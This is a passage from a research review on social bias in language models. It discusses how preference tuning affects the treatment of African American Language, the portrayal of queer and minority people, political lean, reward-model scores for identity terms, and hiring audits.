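Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3, from 2020, with GPT-3.5 bears on whether tuning is the cause, because only GPT-3.5 was trained on human feedback. When the prompt named Black people, the adjectives most associated with them scored 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The adjectives most associated with AAL scored −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, which is not a significant difference.

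According to the paper's abstract, aligning models with human preferences widens the discrepancy between covert and overt stereotypes. This is accurate, but the discrepancy grew because the overt stereotypes improved, so it doesn't show that feedback made the models more prejudiced against AAL. The comparison also used only nine prompts and one pair of models, and OpenAI had changed other things between the two, including their training text. It could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

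Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, had better material because they used open models from 2023 whose developers had released most of the intermediate versions. This let them separate the effects of training on example conversations from those of preference tuning. They gave the models transcripts of a word game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word, and the model had to guess the word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian.

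The base models did about equally badly with all three groups, guessing around 5% of the words for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. The gap between the groups was about one percentage point. After tuning, it was as much as 17.1 points. Nearly all of the increase came from the example conversations:

| Training on example conversations | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Mistral SFT | +29.3 points | +20.3 points | +15.2 points |
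| Mistral to OpenChat | +36.3 points | +27.9 points | +20.3 points |

Preference tuning then changed much less. It brought a further significant gain for American English in one model, Zephyr, and no significant change in another, Starling. The full process improved results for everyone, but most for Americans. A Nigerian user would still have been better off with the finished model than with the base model.

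The result shows when the gap became visible, but it doesn't prove that tuning created it. A model that gets 8% right can't have a 17-point gap between groups, however poorly it handles Indian English. Base models aren't trained to follow a description of a game, so they may already have had an uneven grasp of the three varieties that this test couldn't detect until the example conversations taught them to play. A fairer test would use a task that base models already do well, such as predicting the next word in each variety.

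Another of Ryan and colleagues' findings supports the idea that the content of the examples matters. About 13% of Tülu 2's examples weren't in English, though its developers had meant them to be, and the model got better at answering questions in most of the other languages tested. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English, and on one of the tests it got worse in six of nine languages.

They also found that bias in a reward model doesn't always carry over to the assistant. Starling's reward model scored nearly every other country below the United States on a set of opinionated questions, but the assistant tuned with it didn't seem to acquire this bias. The lower scores that some reward models give to AAL might also affect assistants less than the tuning formula predicts.

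### Where the standard comes from

The evidence so far suggests that preference tuning plays a smaller role than its critics often assume. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, argues that raters promote standard English because they are told to prioritise correctness and consistency. That is plausible, but Nayeem and Rafiei's counts suggest that the preference was already in the web text, and that later training data lean only a little further the same way. They searched for words that differ between American and British English, like "color" and "colour". In C4, the web dataset, 75% of the spellings and 67% of the vocabulary were American. In 21 public datasets for later training, the combined figure was 76%, and in those for preferences, rewards and safety it was 81%.

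The opposite theory, that raters bring their own dialect into the model, became popular in 2024 because ChatGPT used the word "delve" a lot. An article by Alex Hern in *The Guardian* traced this to workers in Africa, where the word was supposedly common in business English. Ugwuanyi checked a large collection of news writing and found that "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, while Nigeria was not near the top. News writing isn't business English, so the check doesn't quite refute the theory, but there seems to have been little evidence for it to begin with.

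Preference tuning should most affect the variety of English the assistant writes, but none of the before-and-after comparisons measured that. Ryan and colleagues counted correct guesses, and Hofmann and colleagues measured adjectives. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did measure a preference for standard continuations, and found it strongest after sentences with double negatives like "ain't nobody", but all six of its models were already tuned. An experiment could repeat Fleisig and colleagues' feature counts on one open model before any tuning, after training on the example conversations, and after preference tuning. If the dialect features disappeared only at the last step, the raters' choices would be the likely cause.

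### Four mechanisms

Smith and colleagues offer a way to sort these results. They apply the concept of standard language ideology to language models and identify four mechanisms through which it works.

Legitimation means treating one variety as correct and appropriate and the rest as deficient. The feature counts and spelling results measure part of this, because they show which variety an assistant uses when nobody has chosen one. They don't show whether users come to see that variety as more correct. Smith and colleagues also connect worse service, such as Rufus's, to a history of treating some varieties as less deserving of support. That connection is looser, since a model could misunderstand Indian English just from having too few training examples of it.

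The matched-guise experiments measure stereotyping, in which the way people speak is taken as a sign of their character. Fleisig and colleagues' ratings measure it from the user's side. Stereotyping has by far the most evidence of the four.

Appropriation means taking value from a community's language while giving the community neither credit nor control. Smith and colleagues' example is a "Gen Z Translator" for ChatGPT that frequently produces AAL and presents it as Gen Z slang. None of the experiments measures appropriation. To do so, a researcher would have to find out who uses such text and who makes money from it, which test prompts cannot reveal.

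Erasure means pushing a language variety out of sight. Replies that drop 97% of a user's dialect features leave the user's own message intact, so they are less direct evidence of erasure than cases where a model edits or continues someone's text and replaces their wording with its own. Smith and colleagues also class refusals to answer and overzealous moderation as erasure, but these experiments did not count them.

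No default avoids all four. An assistant that never writes in dialect contributes to erasure, while one that always mirrors the user risks stereotyping, as GPT-4's imitations did. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is correct, and they are more concerned that a few companies make the choice with little say from the dialect's speakers.

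## How do models portray people whose identity is named?

The dialect experiments provide only slight evidence of reduction to the difference, the fourth of the six conditions. Researchers can test for it by naming a person's identity in the prompt, asking about something ordinary, and recording which subjects the model brings up.

*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) reports the most direct test of this kind. It defines "discursive othering" as a pattern in which text about a marginalised group centres on the group's identity and marginalisation, while text about dominant groups covers the full variety of human experience. This differs from stereotyping, which assigns traits to people. For example, a story about a gay accountant could avoid every stereotyped trait and still be entirely about coming out.

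In one published pair of answers, Google's Gemma 3 plays a man whose friend asks about his holiday plans. As a "cis man" (one who isn't transgender), he talks about keeping the family gathering small because his parents are getting old. As a "gay man", he complains that his aunt asked at Christmas dinner whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Neither answer is objectionable, so the important measure is how often each kind appears.

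### Measuring the difference in topics

Ghosal and colleagues compared three sets of identity phrases. The queer set had 20 phrases, such as "gay man" and "nonbinary person", and the unmarked set had only "man", "woman" and "person". The third set had labels for majority identities, such as "cis man" and "straight woman", to test whether any label at all changes the text.

Four open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5) each wrote 18,600 answers in each of five settings: housing, medical appointments, everyday conversation, letters of recommendation and work. Sometimes the model played the person with the named identity, and sometimes it played the landlord, doctor, friend, professor or supervisor. The prompts gave very little other information. In several medical prompts, the patient says only "Hi, doctor."

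Software then sorted the answers for each model and setting into topics, and the researchers calculated what share of each group's answers fell into each topic. Their measure, topic divergence, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two groups' shares. Suppose that 90% of a model's holiday answers for "man" are about travel and 10% are about family conflict, while the answers for "gay man" split evenly. (These numbers are invented.) Averaging the two groups gives a mixture of 70% travel and 30% conflict. The divergence is the average distance of the groups from this mixture:

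distance for "man" = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.17

distance for "gay man" = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.13

topic divergence = (0.17 + 0.13) ÷ 2 = 0.15

A score of 0 means that the two groups have identical shares, and 1 means that they have no topic in common.

For all four models in every setting, the topics for queer people differed statistically significantly from those for both other groups. With this many answers, even a small difference would be significant. Scores from different models or settings aren't comparable, because the software builds a new set of topics each time. Some topics also aren't subjects of conversation. The most typical words of one gpt-oss topic are "json", "role", "assistant" and "content", so it seems to be a cluster of badly formatted answers.

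Discrimination and misgendering came up more often when the model played a queer person. Medical conversations with queer patients turned disproportionately to sexual health and gender transition. The researchers compare this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which doctors ask transgender patients about their gender during visits for unrelated problems.

Topic divergence measures difference, though, and a group's answers can be different without being narrow. In the invented example, the score would still be 0.15 if the two groups swapped places, and the gay man's answers are spread more evenly over the two topics than the other man's. To measure narrowness directly, researchers would have to count the topics in each group's answers and measure how evenly the answers are spread across them.

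### Can readers tell?

Ghosal and colleagues also took 204 of the everyday conversations from each of two models, Gemma and Llama, removed the identity words, and asked three LGBTQ+ annotators to judge whether the person in each text was queer. Half of the conversations had been written for queer identities.

Some correct guesses are luck, so the researchers assumed that each text was either ambiguous, giving each annotator a 50% chance of being right, or clear, with annotators right at some fixed rate. They then estimated which mix of the two kinds best explained the guesses. They estimated that 38% of Gemma's queer texts and 74% of Llama's were clear, and that annotators recognised these almost every time. For Gemma, this implies that all three annotators would say "queer" for about 45% of the queer texts, with 37 points coming from clear texts and 8 from ambiguous texts that all three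 guessed correctly by chance.

The annotators could also answer "undecided", which the researchers counted as a guess of "queer". This could have inflated the estimates, but counting it as "not queer" lowers them only to 37% and 70%. The estimates for the non-queer texts depend more on that choice.

A text can signal someone's identity without reducing them to it. A gay man who mentions his boyfriend reveals no more about his sexuality than a straight man who mentions his girlfriend, but readers rarely think of the straight man's remark as a statement about sexuality. Some of the 74% may only mention a partner in passing.

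### Results that limit the claim

Letters of recommendation covered much the same topics for all three groups. A model can therefore name a student's identity without changing the topics it covers, at least in a text with a form as fixed as a letter's.

The wording of the letters still differed. After removing the identity terms, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify each student's group from the remaining words. For Gemma's letters, it correctly identified 92% of those for queer students, 67% of those for students with a named majority identity, and 62% of those for unmarked students. The words most typical of the queer letters included "resilience", "strength" and "navigating". Consistently praising gay students for their resilience changes the substance of their letters, even if software assigns them the same topic as the others.

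These percentages may partly reflect group size, because the queer set had 20 phrases and the other two sets had 12 combined. If the classifier learned from the groups in those proportions, it would have tended to guess the most common label, which would raise its accuracy on queer texts. But for Qwen's letters, it was more accurate on unmarked students (84%) than on queer students (73%), so group size can't explain all the results.

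Naming a majority identity changed the text too. In everyday conversation, Qwen's most typical words for straight and cisgender people included "electrician", "plumbing", "sports" and "buddies", which also form a stereotype. In Gemma's medical conversations, pronouns and hormone levels came up more often when the prompt described the patient as cisgender or straight than when it gave no label, probably because people mostly write "cis" when they are already discussing gender.

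So part of the effect comes from naming any identity. But with gpt-oss and Qwen, a queer label made at least one medical topic significantly more common, while a majority label did this for none.

### When does a difference in topics narrow people?

Ghosal and colleagues say realistic stories about discrimination should reflect that queer people in India are more likely than others to face it at work. In neutral settings, they want models to portray queer people with the same range of ordinary experiences as anyone else, except where research has documented a difference.

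This rule works well in medicine. A doctor has good reason to ask about hormone treatment before prescribing certain drugs, but not before setting a broken arm. The rule is harder to apply to a conversation about the holidays. Gay men may well have more to say about disapproving relatives than straight men do, and a model that never mentioned such relatives would leave out something true. To judge whether the aunt at Christmas dinner is a distortion, we would need to compare how often models mention her with how often real gay men would. The study has no answers from queer people to the same prompts, so it shows that the models treat the groups differently but not that they exaggerate.

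The prompts may also have encouraged the result. An actor told only to play "a gay man" would reasonably assume that the detail mattered. A fairer test would mention the identity incidentally, perhaps by having a user refer to his husband and, several messages later, ask for help with a spreadsheet.

An older study, *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), did compare models' descriptions with human ones, though only for race. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 2,700 descriptions of people from 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender, using prompts like "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The models' descriptions of Black and White people contained more words from published lists of stereotypes than descriptions crowdworkers had written from the same kind of prompt.

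The lists were a poor measure. Of the words on the list for Black people, the models used only the flattering ones, such as "tall" and "athletic", and GPT-3.5 used words from that list more often for White people than for Black people. Cheng and colleagues therefore also looked for words that appeared significantly more often for a marked group than for an unmarked one, taking "White" and "man" as unmarked.

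This showed much clearer differences. GPT-4 described one White man as having pale skin and needing to be careful with his sunscreen. It described a Middle Eastern nonbinary person as wearing eyeliner in honour of ancient Egyptian royalty and having hair like "the swirling sands of the desert". Words like "culture", "heritage" and "proud" distinguished several of the non-White groups, while words like "gender", "identity", "norms" and "expectations" distinguished nonbinary people. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the descriptions of nonbinary people are exclusively about their relationship to their gender.

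That comes close to meeting the fourth condition, although asking a model to describe itself as a nonbinary person practically requests it. The stories the same researchers generated are better evidence because the task was to write a plot. Apart from the group labels, the only words that distinguished stories about unmarked groups were "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and stories about women of colour often described them as determined and hard-working.

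None of the most distinctive words in the descriptions was negative. In Brons's terms, the descriptions present people as alien but not as inferior. Cheng and colleagues suggest that raters could have approved such descriptions because the closest criterion to stereotyping that OpenAI had published for them was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class". Praise for a Black woman's strength doesn't denigrate anyone. But OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it trained these particular models, so the researchers don't settle on a cause.

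They also cite 2023 work by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5 represented demographic groups as largely homogeneous. Researchers often call it flattening when members of a group are portrayed as more alike than they are. Flattening can happen even when topics don't differ between groups, for example if a model gives gay men the same subjects as everyone else but portrays every gay man the same way.

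### Insiders and outsiders

A model can also treat a group as other by writing about it from an outsider's position. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) asked five models to write interviews between a reporter and local people in one of ten countries. Another model then judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider.

| Setting of the interview | Scripts with an outsider as reporter, lowest to highest of the five models |
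|---|---|
| United States | 5% to 21% |
| India | 19% to 51% |
| China | 42% to 52% |
| Papua New Guinea | 73% to 94% |

Although the prompts didn't give the reporter a nationality, the models mostly wrote the reporter as someone at home in America, which is good evidence of a norm, the first condition. They also had the reporter ask Americans about their opinions and people outside America about their traditions. The most distinctive words for the United States included "individualism" and "inclusion", while those for Papua New Guinea included "tribes" and "ceremonial", and those for China included "piety" and "lantern".

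Wan and colleagues suspect that the models contain more information about the United States. The figures for India fit this explanation, since much Indian writing online is in English.

For a later audit, *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) collected about 376,000 Reddit posts containing questions, from forums connected with seven countries, and had three small open models answer them. All three mostly answered as outsiders, though Ministral took an insider's position about 11 percentage points more often than Gemma or Llama. The researchers warn against comparing countries, because people in the Korean forums asked about different things from people in the Russian ones. The audit therefore doesn't show that any model treats some countries as more foreign than others.

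An outsider's position is also the honest one for a chatbot, which has no first-hand experience of a place like Seoul. Answers written from an insider's position were more likely to be judged empathetic, but Wan and colleagues point out that a phrase like "I understand how frustrating that is" can count towards both judgments. They found the models unfair because they were inconsistent, writing as insiders for Americans and as outsiders for most other people.

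In some experiments, researchers instruct a model to cast somebody as the other. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) had four models write debates between a "modern" expert and a "stereotyped" one, with the model choosing both experts' groups from a list of five. Arabs got the stereotyped role in at least 89% of the debates about terrorism and religion, compared with the 20% expected by chance. But the prompt required a stereotyped group, so the result mainly shows that the models have learned the stereotype, not that they would produce it without being asked for one.

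### Portrayals before and after tuning

The studies described so far all tested models that developers had already tuned. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after tuning. It covered two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama, all from 2023, each in four versions: the base model, one trained on example answers, one trained with DPO alone, and one trained with both.

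The models continued sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and". The prompts covered 50 gender identities, and a classifier labelled each continuation as positive, neutral or negative about the person. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, continuations were negative for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than for a comparison group with binary identities.

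| Model | Base | Examples only | DPO only | Examples, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The full process widened the gap in three of the four models. In Llama 13B, nearly all of the widening came from the training on examples. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, DPO added about 3 points after that training, which is among the clearest evidence that preference tuning itself can worsen a portrayal.

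DPO alone had mixed effects across models trained on the same preference data. Ovalle and colleagues write that it reduced the gap in three models, but the reduction in Llama 7B was 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. DPO alone more than doubled the gap in Llama 13B.

Many of the changes made the stories more tragic. One prompt began with a person called Gentle who was living "as an out and proud bigender person". The base version of Llama 13B described a transition that was slow but important to the couple. After DPO, Gentle was "living a lie" and afraid of being fired. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen continuations that had gone from neutral to strongly negative, and found that social rejection, hardship and sexual situations were the most common themes. The classifier counts both sadness and contempt as negative, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a story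 is contemptuous. But when Alex's gender leads to misery much more often than anyone else's does, it becomes the subject of the story.

The preference data may explain this. Ovalle and colleagues searched the three datasets behind these models for words such as "transgender" and "non binary". They found 1,043 examples in a dataset drawn from Reddit, 250 in one of human ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 12 in the third. The Reddit examples include arguments about whether transgender athletes should compete, and some examples from the other datasets contain insults meant to show a model what to refuse. The researchers suspect that training only on the preferred answers is risky here, because the model is never shown the worse answers they were compared with, but they didn't test this.

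Tuning could also narrow a portrayal without any data about the group. Zhang and colleagues showed that if raters slightly prefer familiar text, tuning raises the original probabilities to some power. Suppose that power is 2, each theme counts as a single answer, and a base model writes about family conflict in 30% of its holiday stories for gay men and about each of seven other themes in 10%. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities raises family conflict to 56%, because 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 7 × 0.01) = 0.56. If the stories for straight men start evenly divided among ten themes, they stay that way. The same training would then narrow only the portrayal of gay men, although no rater had expressed a view about either group. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but researchers could do so with the models that Ovalle and colleagues used.

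### How reward models score identity

Ovalle and colleagues also used the changes in answers' probabilities to measure what the DPO models had learned to reward. They paired each hostile statement, such as "Transgender people are unfit for professional work", with a version about a group with a binary identity. In seven of the eight DPO models, the version about gender-diverse people had the higher reward significantly more than half the time, and in Llama 13B with both kinds of training it did so 92% of the time.

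This may be less bad than it sounds, because the prompt asked which of the two groups a statement was more likely to be about, so a model that had become better at recognising common prejudices would also score higher. The rewards also don't predict the portrayals very well. DPO alone narrowed the gap in portrayals for Pythia 6.9B, yet that model rewarded the hostile statement about gender-diverse people in 72% of pairs.

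Separate reward models give low scores to some identity words even outside hostile sentences. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* reports how reward models scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. One model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists" and just above a fragment of computer code. Another put "blacks" near the bottom of its list, not far from "Hitler". Hostile writers tend to use both plurals, so the low scores may partly reflect the text in which those words often appear.

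The neutral phrase "Black people" is a better test. On a website where volunteers compare thousands of things, people and ideas in pairs, it ranked about 203rd. The ten reward models, scoring the same list, ranked it 6,591st on average. The volunteers aren't a representative sample, and they answered a slightly different question. The rankings also differed on other sensitive subjects. For example, the volunteers ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, and the models ranked it 5,913th.

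One result suggests that the models are avoiding identity words rather than disparaging the people they name. "Jews" was among one reward model's lowest-scoring short answers to questions about both the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. If the model had learned to disparage Jews, it should have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question. The researchers conjecture that harmlessness training may be responsible, because identity words appear so often in the unsafe answers that raters reject.

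If it is correct, the same training could produce two opposite faults. A penalty on identity words would make the model mention gay or Jewish people less often when the prompt doesn't name them. When a prompt does name them, as in the study by Ghosal and colleagues, the model may write about little besides their identity. An assistant with both faults would treat these identities as a special subject, which is roughly what it means for them to be marked.

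Preference data may not fully explain the scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favour words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favour words about love and relationships. The difference was moderate, but it appeared even between models that shared a developer and preference data, and the researchers traced it to the base models' word predictions. When they trained new reward models on identical data, the difference was hard to remove through training.

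The researchers didn't test identity words, though this would be fairly easy because they have already built the models. If "Black people" scored low in both model families after the same training, the preference data would be the more likely cause. If it scored low in only one family, the base model would be the more likely cause.

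## Are the people outside the default the same people society excludes?

Researchers mostly test models on groups that society already marginalises, such as speakers of African American Language and transgender people. These studies can show that a model treats those groups worse, but not whether it also excludes people who weren't tested. If preference tuning copied a social hierarchy, the people a model treats as outsiders should mostly be those near the bottom of it, such as racial minorities, disabled people and the poor, while a well-off Mormon pensioner should fall within the default.

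### Whose opinions do models match?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine early models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared each model's answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. A model scores 1 if its answers have the same distribution as the group's, and the score falls further the more distant its answers are from the group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale and the model always picks the next step, "a fair amount", the score is 0.67.

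The table compares GPT-3, a base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

| Group | GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
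| Black | 0.796 | 0.701 |
| White | 0.784 | 0.698 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |

The tuned model's answers matched all of these groups, even liberals, less closely than the base model's did. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, so it couldn't match any group whose members disagree. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden 99% of the time, which Santurkar and colleagues compare to a caricature of a liberal.

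The order of the groups changed too. GPT-3 matched poorer and less educated people best, while text-davinci-003 matched richer and more educated people best. The second pattern would be expected if the model had copied society's hierarchy. But the racial gaps were tiny in both models, and White Americans scored slightly below Black Americans.

Religion fits the prediction badly. Atheists were the second-worst match among 12 religious categories for GPT-3 but the second-best for text-davinci-003, and people who attend services more than once a week ended up with a lower score (0.689) than those who never go (0.700). Santurkar and colleagues also list Mormons, widowed people and people over 65 among the groups that all nine models represented poorly. The age finding applies mainly to base models, since the gap between old and young had nearly vanished in text-davinci-003.

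OpenAI didn't build text-davinci-003 directly on this version of GPT-3, so the table isn't a clean comparison of before and after. AI21 Labs' tuned model showed little of the same shift. The groups OpenAI's model matched best resembled the raters OpenAI had described, who were mostly young graduates, but the researchers couldn't check whether OpenAI had trained it on those raters' choices.

Reward models gave nearly the opposite result. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 of these survey questions. The scores best matched the answers of Southerners with little formal education. People with low incomes also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with extreme political views ranked low. The models' rankings of income groups were similar (a correlation of 0.91), but their rankings of ethnic groups were much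 less so (0.30), which is evidence against a racial hierarchy shared by all seven.

These results don't show that raters think like poor Southerners. Elle had to convert the rewards into probabilities, and a reward model that scores all the answers about equally produces a nearly even split. On a yes-or-no question, an even split perfectly matches a group that divides 50 to 50, but scores only 0.6 against a group that divides 90 to 10. Groups whose members disagree a lot would then rank high whatever they believed. The same effect may have raised the scores of Santurkar and colleagues' base models, the smallest of which usually scored highest.

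Newer assistants still lean liberal, as text-davinci-003 did. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans to 41 models, some of them from 2026. Every model leaned Democratic. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, one of the most conservative, was still to the left of the average woman in the survey. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The lean was strongest on subjects like healthcare and climate. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties.

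Tuning seems to cause much of this. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on a scale where strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. Tuning moved all three models left by 1.0 to 3.4 points, leaving them close to strong Democrats.

But some base models lean left before any tuning. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), a base model chose the majority position of very liberal Democrats over that of very conservative Republicans on 82% of questions. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between a tuned model's answers about Supreme Court cases and the content of its tuning data. This is weak evidence either way, because the preference dataset had relevant documents for only 10 of the 32 cases.

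Multiple-choice answers may also exaggerate the slant that users see. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers pushed a model's internal activations in a partisan direction. The base version then wrote partisan text, while the tuned version kept writing that there are various perspectives on abortion. The paper concludes that tuning leaves the partisan structure intact beneath neutral text. But its score for that structure depends only on the push, so it would have been the same for both versions whatever they wrote.

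A model can also leave people out by not mentioning what matters to them. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that models generally left religion out of their answers to everyday ethical questions. Because many ethical questions don't call for religion, it also surveyed 1,125 people on which questions they would expect to bring it up.

Devout and conservative Americans are therefore outside the default, although they are hardly powerless in society. They may well be outsiders among the people who build and rate chatbots, and that could affect a model more than their standing in the country as a whole.

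### Which writing styles belong to a group?

A preference for one style harms a social group only if the group's members use other styles more than other people do. This is mostly not the case for length and formatting. Raters and reward models often favour long answers with headings and lists, but headings and lists aren't part of any group's everyday speech. This preference disadvantages people who like blunt, short answers, but they come from every class and country. It probably disadvantages people who use oral styles more, because stories and asides are hard to put under headings. Some communities rely on oral styles more than others.

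Preferences for confident and polite wording match social exclusion only in part. Model reviewers' preference for confidence may favour people who learned to sound certain, but it may also count against careful statisticians, who hedge as much as nervous students do. Standards of courtesy differ between cultures, so a rater in one country can mistake another country's plain speaking for rudeness.

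Second-language writing clearly comes from an identifiable group of people. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), native Japanese readers gave it lower ratings on all three dimensions they judged. Six models also rated it lower, without being told who had written it. For both readers and models, the gap was largest on fluency and smallest on solidarity, a measure of social closeness. We would expect this kind of match if the models had copied a social hierarchy, although their penalties were somewhat milder. Part of the penalty is fair, since learners' writing is often less fluent.

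Models can grade second-language writers more leniently than people do. Gayed describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 graded 880 TOEFL essays by Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers. It was more lenient than the human graders with all four groups, and most lenient with the German speakers. The model had been trained on other essays from the same collection, so it might not be as lenient with essays from elsewhere.

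The ranking of whole languages doesn't follow their global prestige either. The general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues used as judges scored Hindi and Hebrew highly, as their reward models did. The judges put Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom, with a gap of 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. This probably matters little to a Hindi speaker whose answers are all in Hindi, but it isn't what we would expect if the judges had learned society's prejudices about languages.

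Dialect is the hardest part of style to separate from group identity. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated AAL texts as significantly less professional in tone than standard English, and their writers as significantly less educated. Eleven also rated the writers as significantly less intelligent. If "professional" excludes a dialect by definition, a rater who prefers professional answers is also choosing between groups of speakers, even though the word seems to describe only style.

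### When models favour minorities and women

Hiring tests give the clearest evidence against the idea that models copy society's hierarchy. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that differed only in the race or gender suggested by the name. The models showed almost no bias when given simple prompts and an instruction to avoid it. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. Meta's description praised diversity, but the effect remained when they deleted those phrases.

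Even without a name to signal race, the models also favoured candidates whose CVs mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. When changing a candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, the model's written reasoning never mentioned either characteristic.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a larger audit, found smaller gaps when it tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back candidates with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. The later models either favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. The reversal may therefore be fading, but GPT-3.5 is the only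 model in the audit from 2023, so the evidence for the start of the trend comes from one model.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares 20 tuned models with human employers in past experiments. The table shows how often each group got a positive response, relative to otherwise identical candidates.

| Candidates | Human employers | Tuned models |
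|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with White | 32% less often | 9% more often |
| Female, compared with male | 4% more often | 13% more often |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% less often | 6% less often |

Of these groups, disabled candidates are the only one that both employers and models disadvantage, and the models' penalty is far smaller. In ten pairs of base and tuned models, tuning multiplied the advantages for women and Black candidates by about five and the penalty for disability by about two and a half.

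These increases are less dramatic than they sound because the base models hardly responded to anything in an application, including the candidate's qualifications. Tuning multiplied the weight on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5. Relative to that weight, the disability penalty shrank, while the two advantages grew slightly.

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the safety examples used to train Olmo 3. Content that supported a group's equality was 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the results, but comparing three groups in one dataset can't establish a cause. Because the examples were conversations, the raters who compare answers may have had little influence on the results.

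Models can favour a group at one step and disadvantage it at another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV, but recommended lower pay for her. In some models, the gap was about 89 cents to the dollar.

### How the same model can do both

These results seem to contradict the insulting adjectives that models attach to AAL speakers. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. They gave people and 11 models the same short descriptions of imaginary applicants. German respondents acting as landlords rated themselves 0.21 points less likely, on a five-point scale, to invite a trans woman to a viewing than to invite a man who wasn't trans. The six tuned models rated trans women between 0 and 0.15 points higher than those men. Yet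 when the models continued sentences from Wikipedia, they wrote toxic text more often about African Americans than about European Americans.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches models to react well to words like "trans" without removing the underlying associations. They didn't examine the tuning data or the models' internals, so this remains a hypothesis.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, asked Llama 3 to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The base model paired "black" with the negative word 64% of the time, and the tuned model did so 91% of the time. When the researchers asked outright whether black and revolvers were related, tuning cut agreement from 50% to 8%. Looking inside the tuned model, they found that it represented "black" as a colour in the pairing task, and they argue that this is why its caution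 about race wasn't triggered.

But if the model treats "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with a revolver because revolvers are often black. The rise to 91% is therefore poor evidence that tuning made racial bias worse. Names like DeShawn and Jake are a better test. With these, the tuned model gave the Black name the negative word only 38.5% of the time, which is less than chance, so recognising race seems to change its answers.

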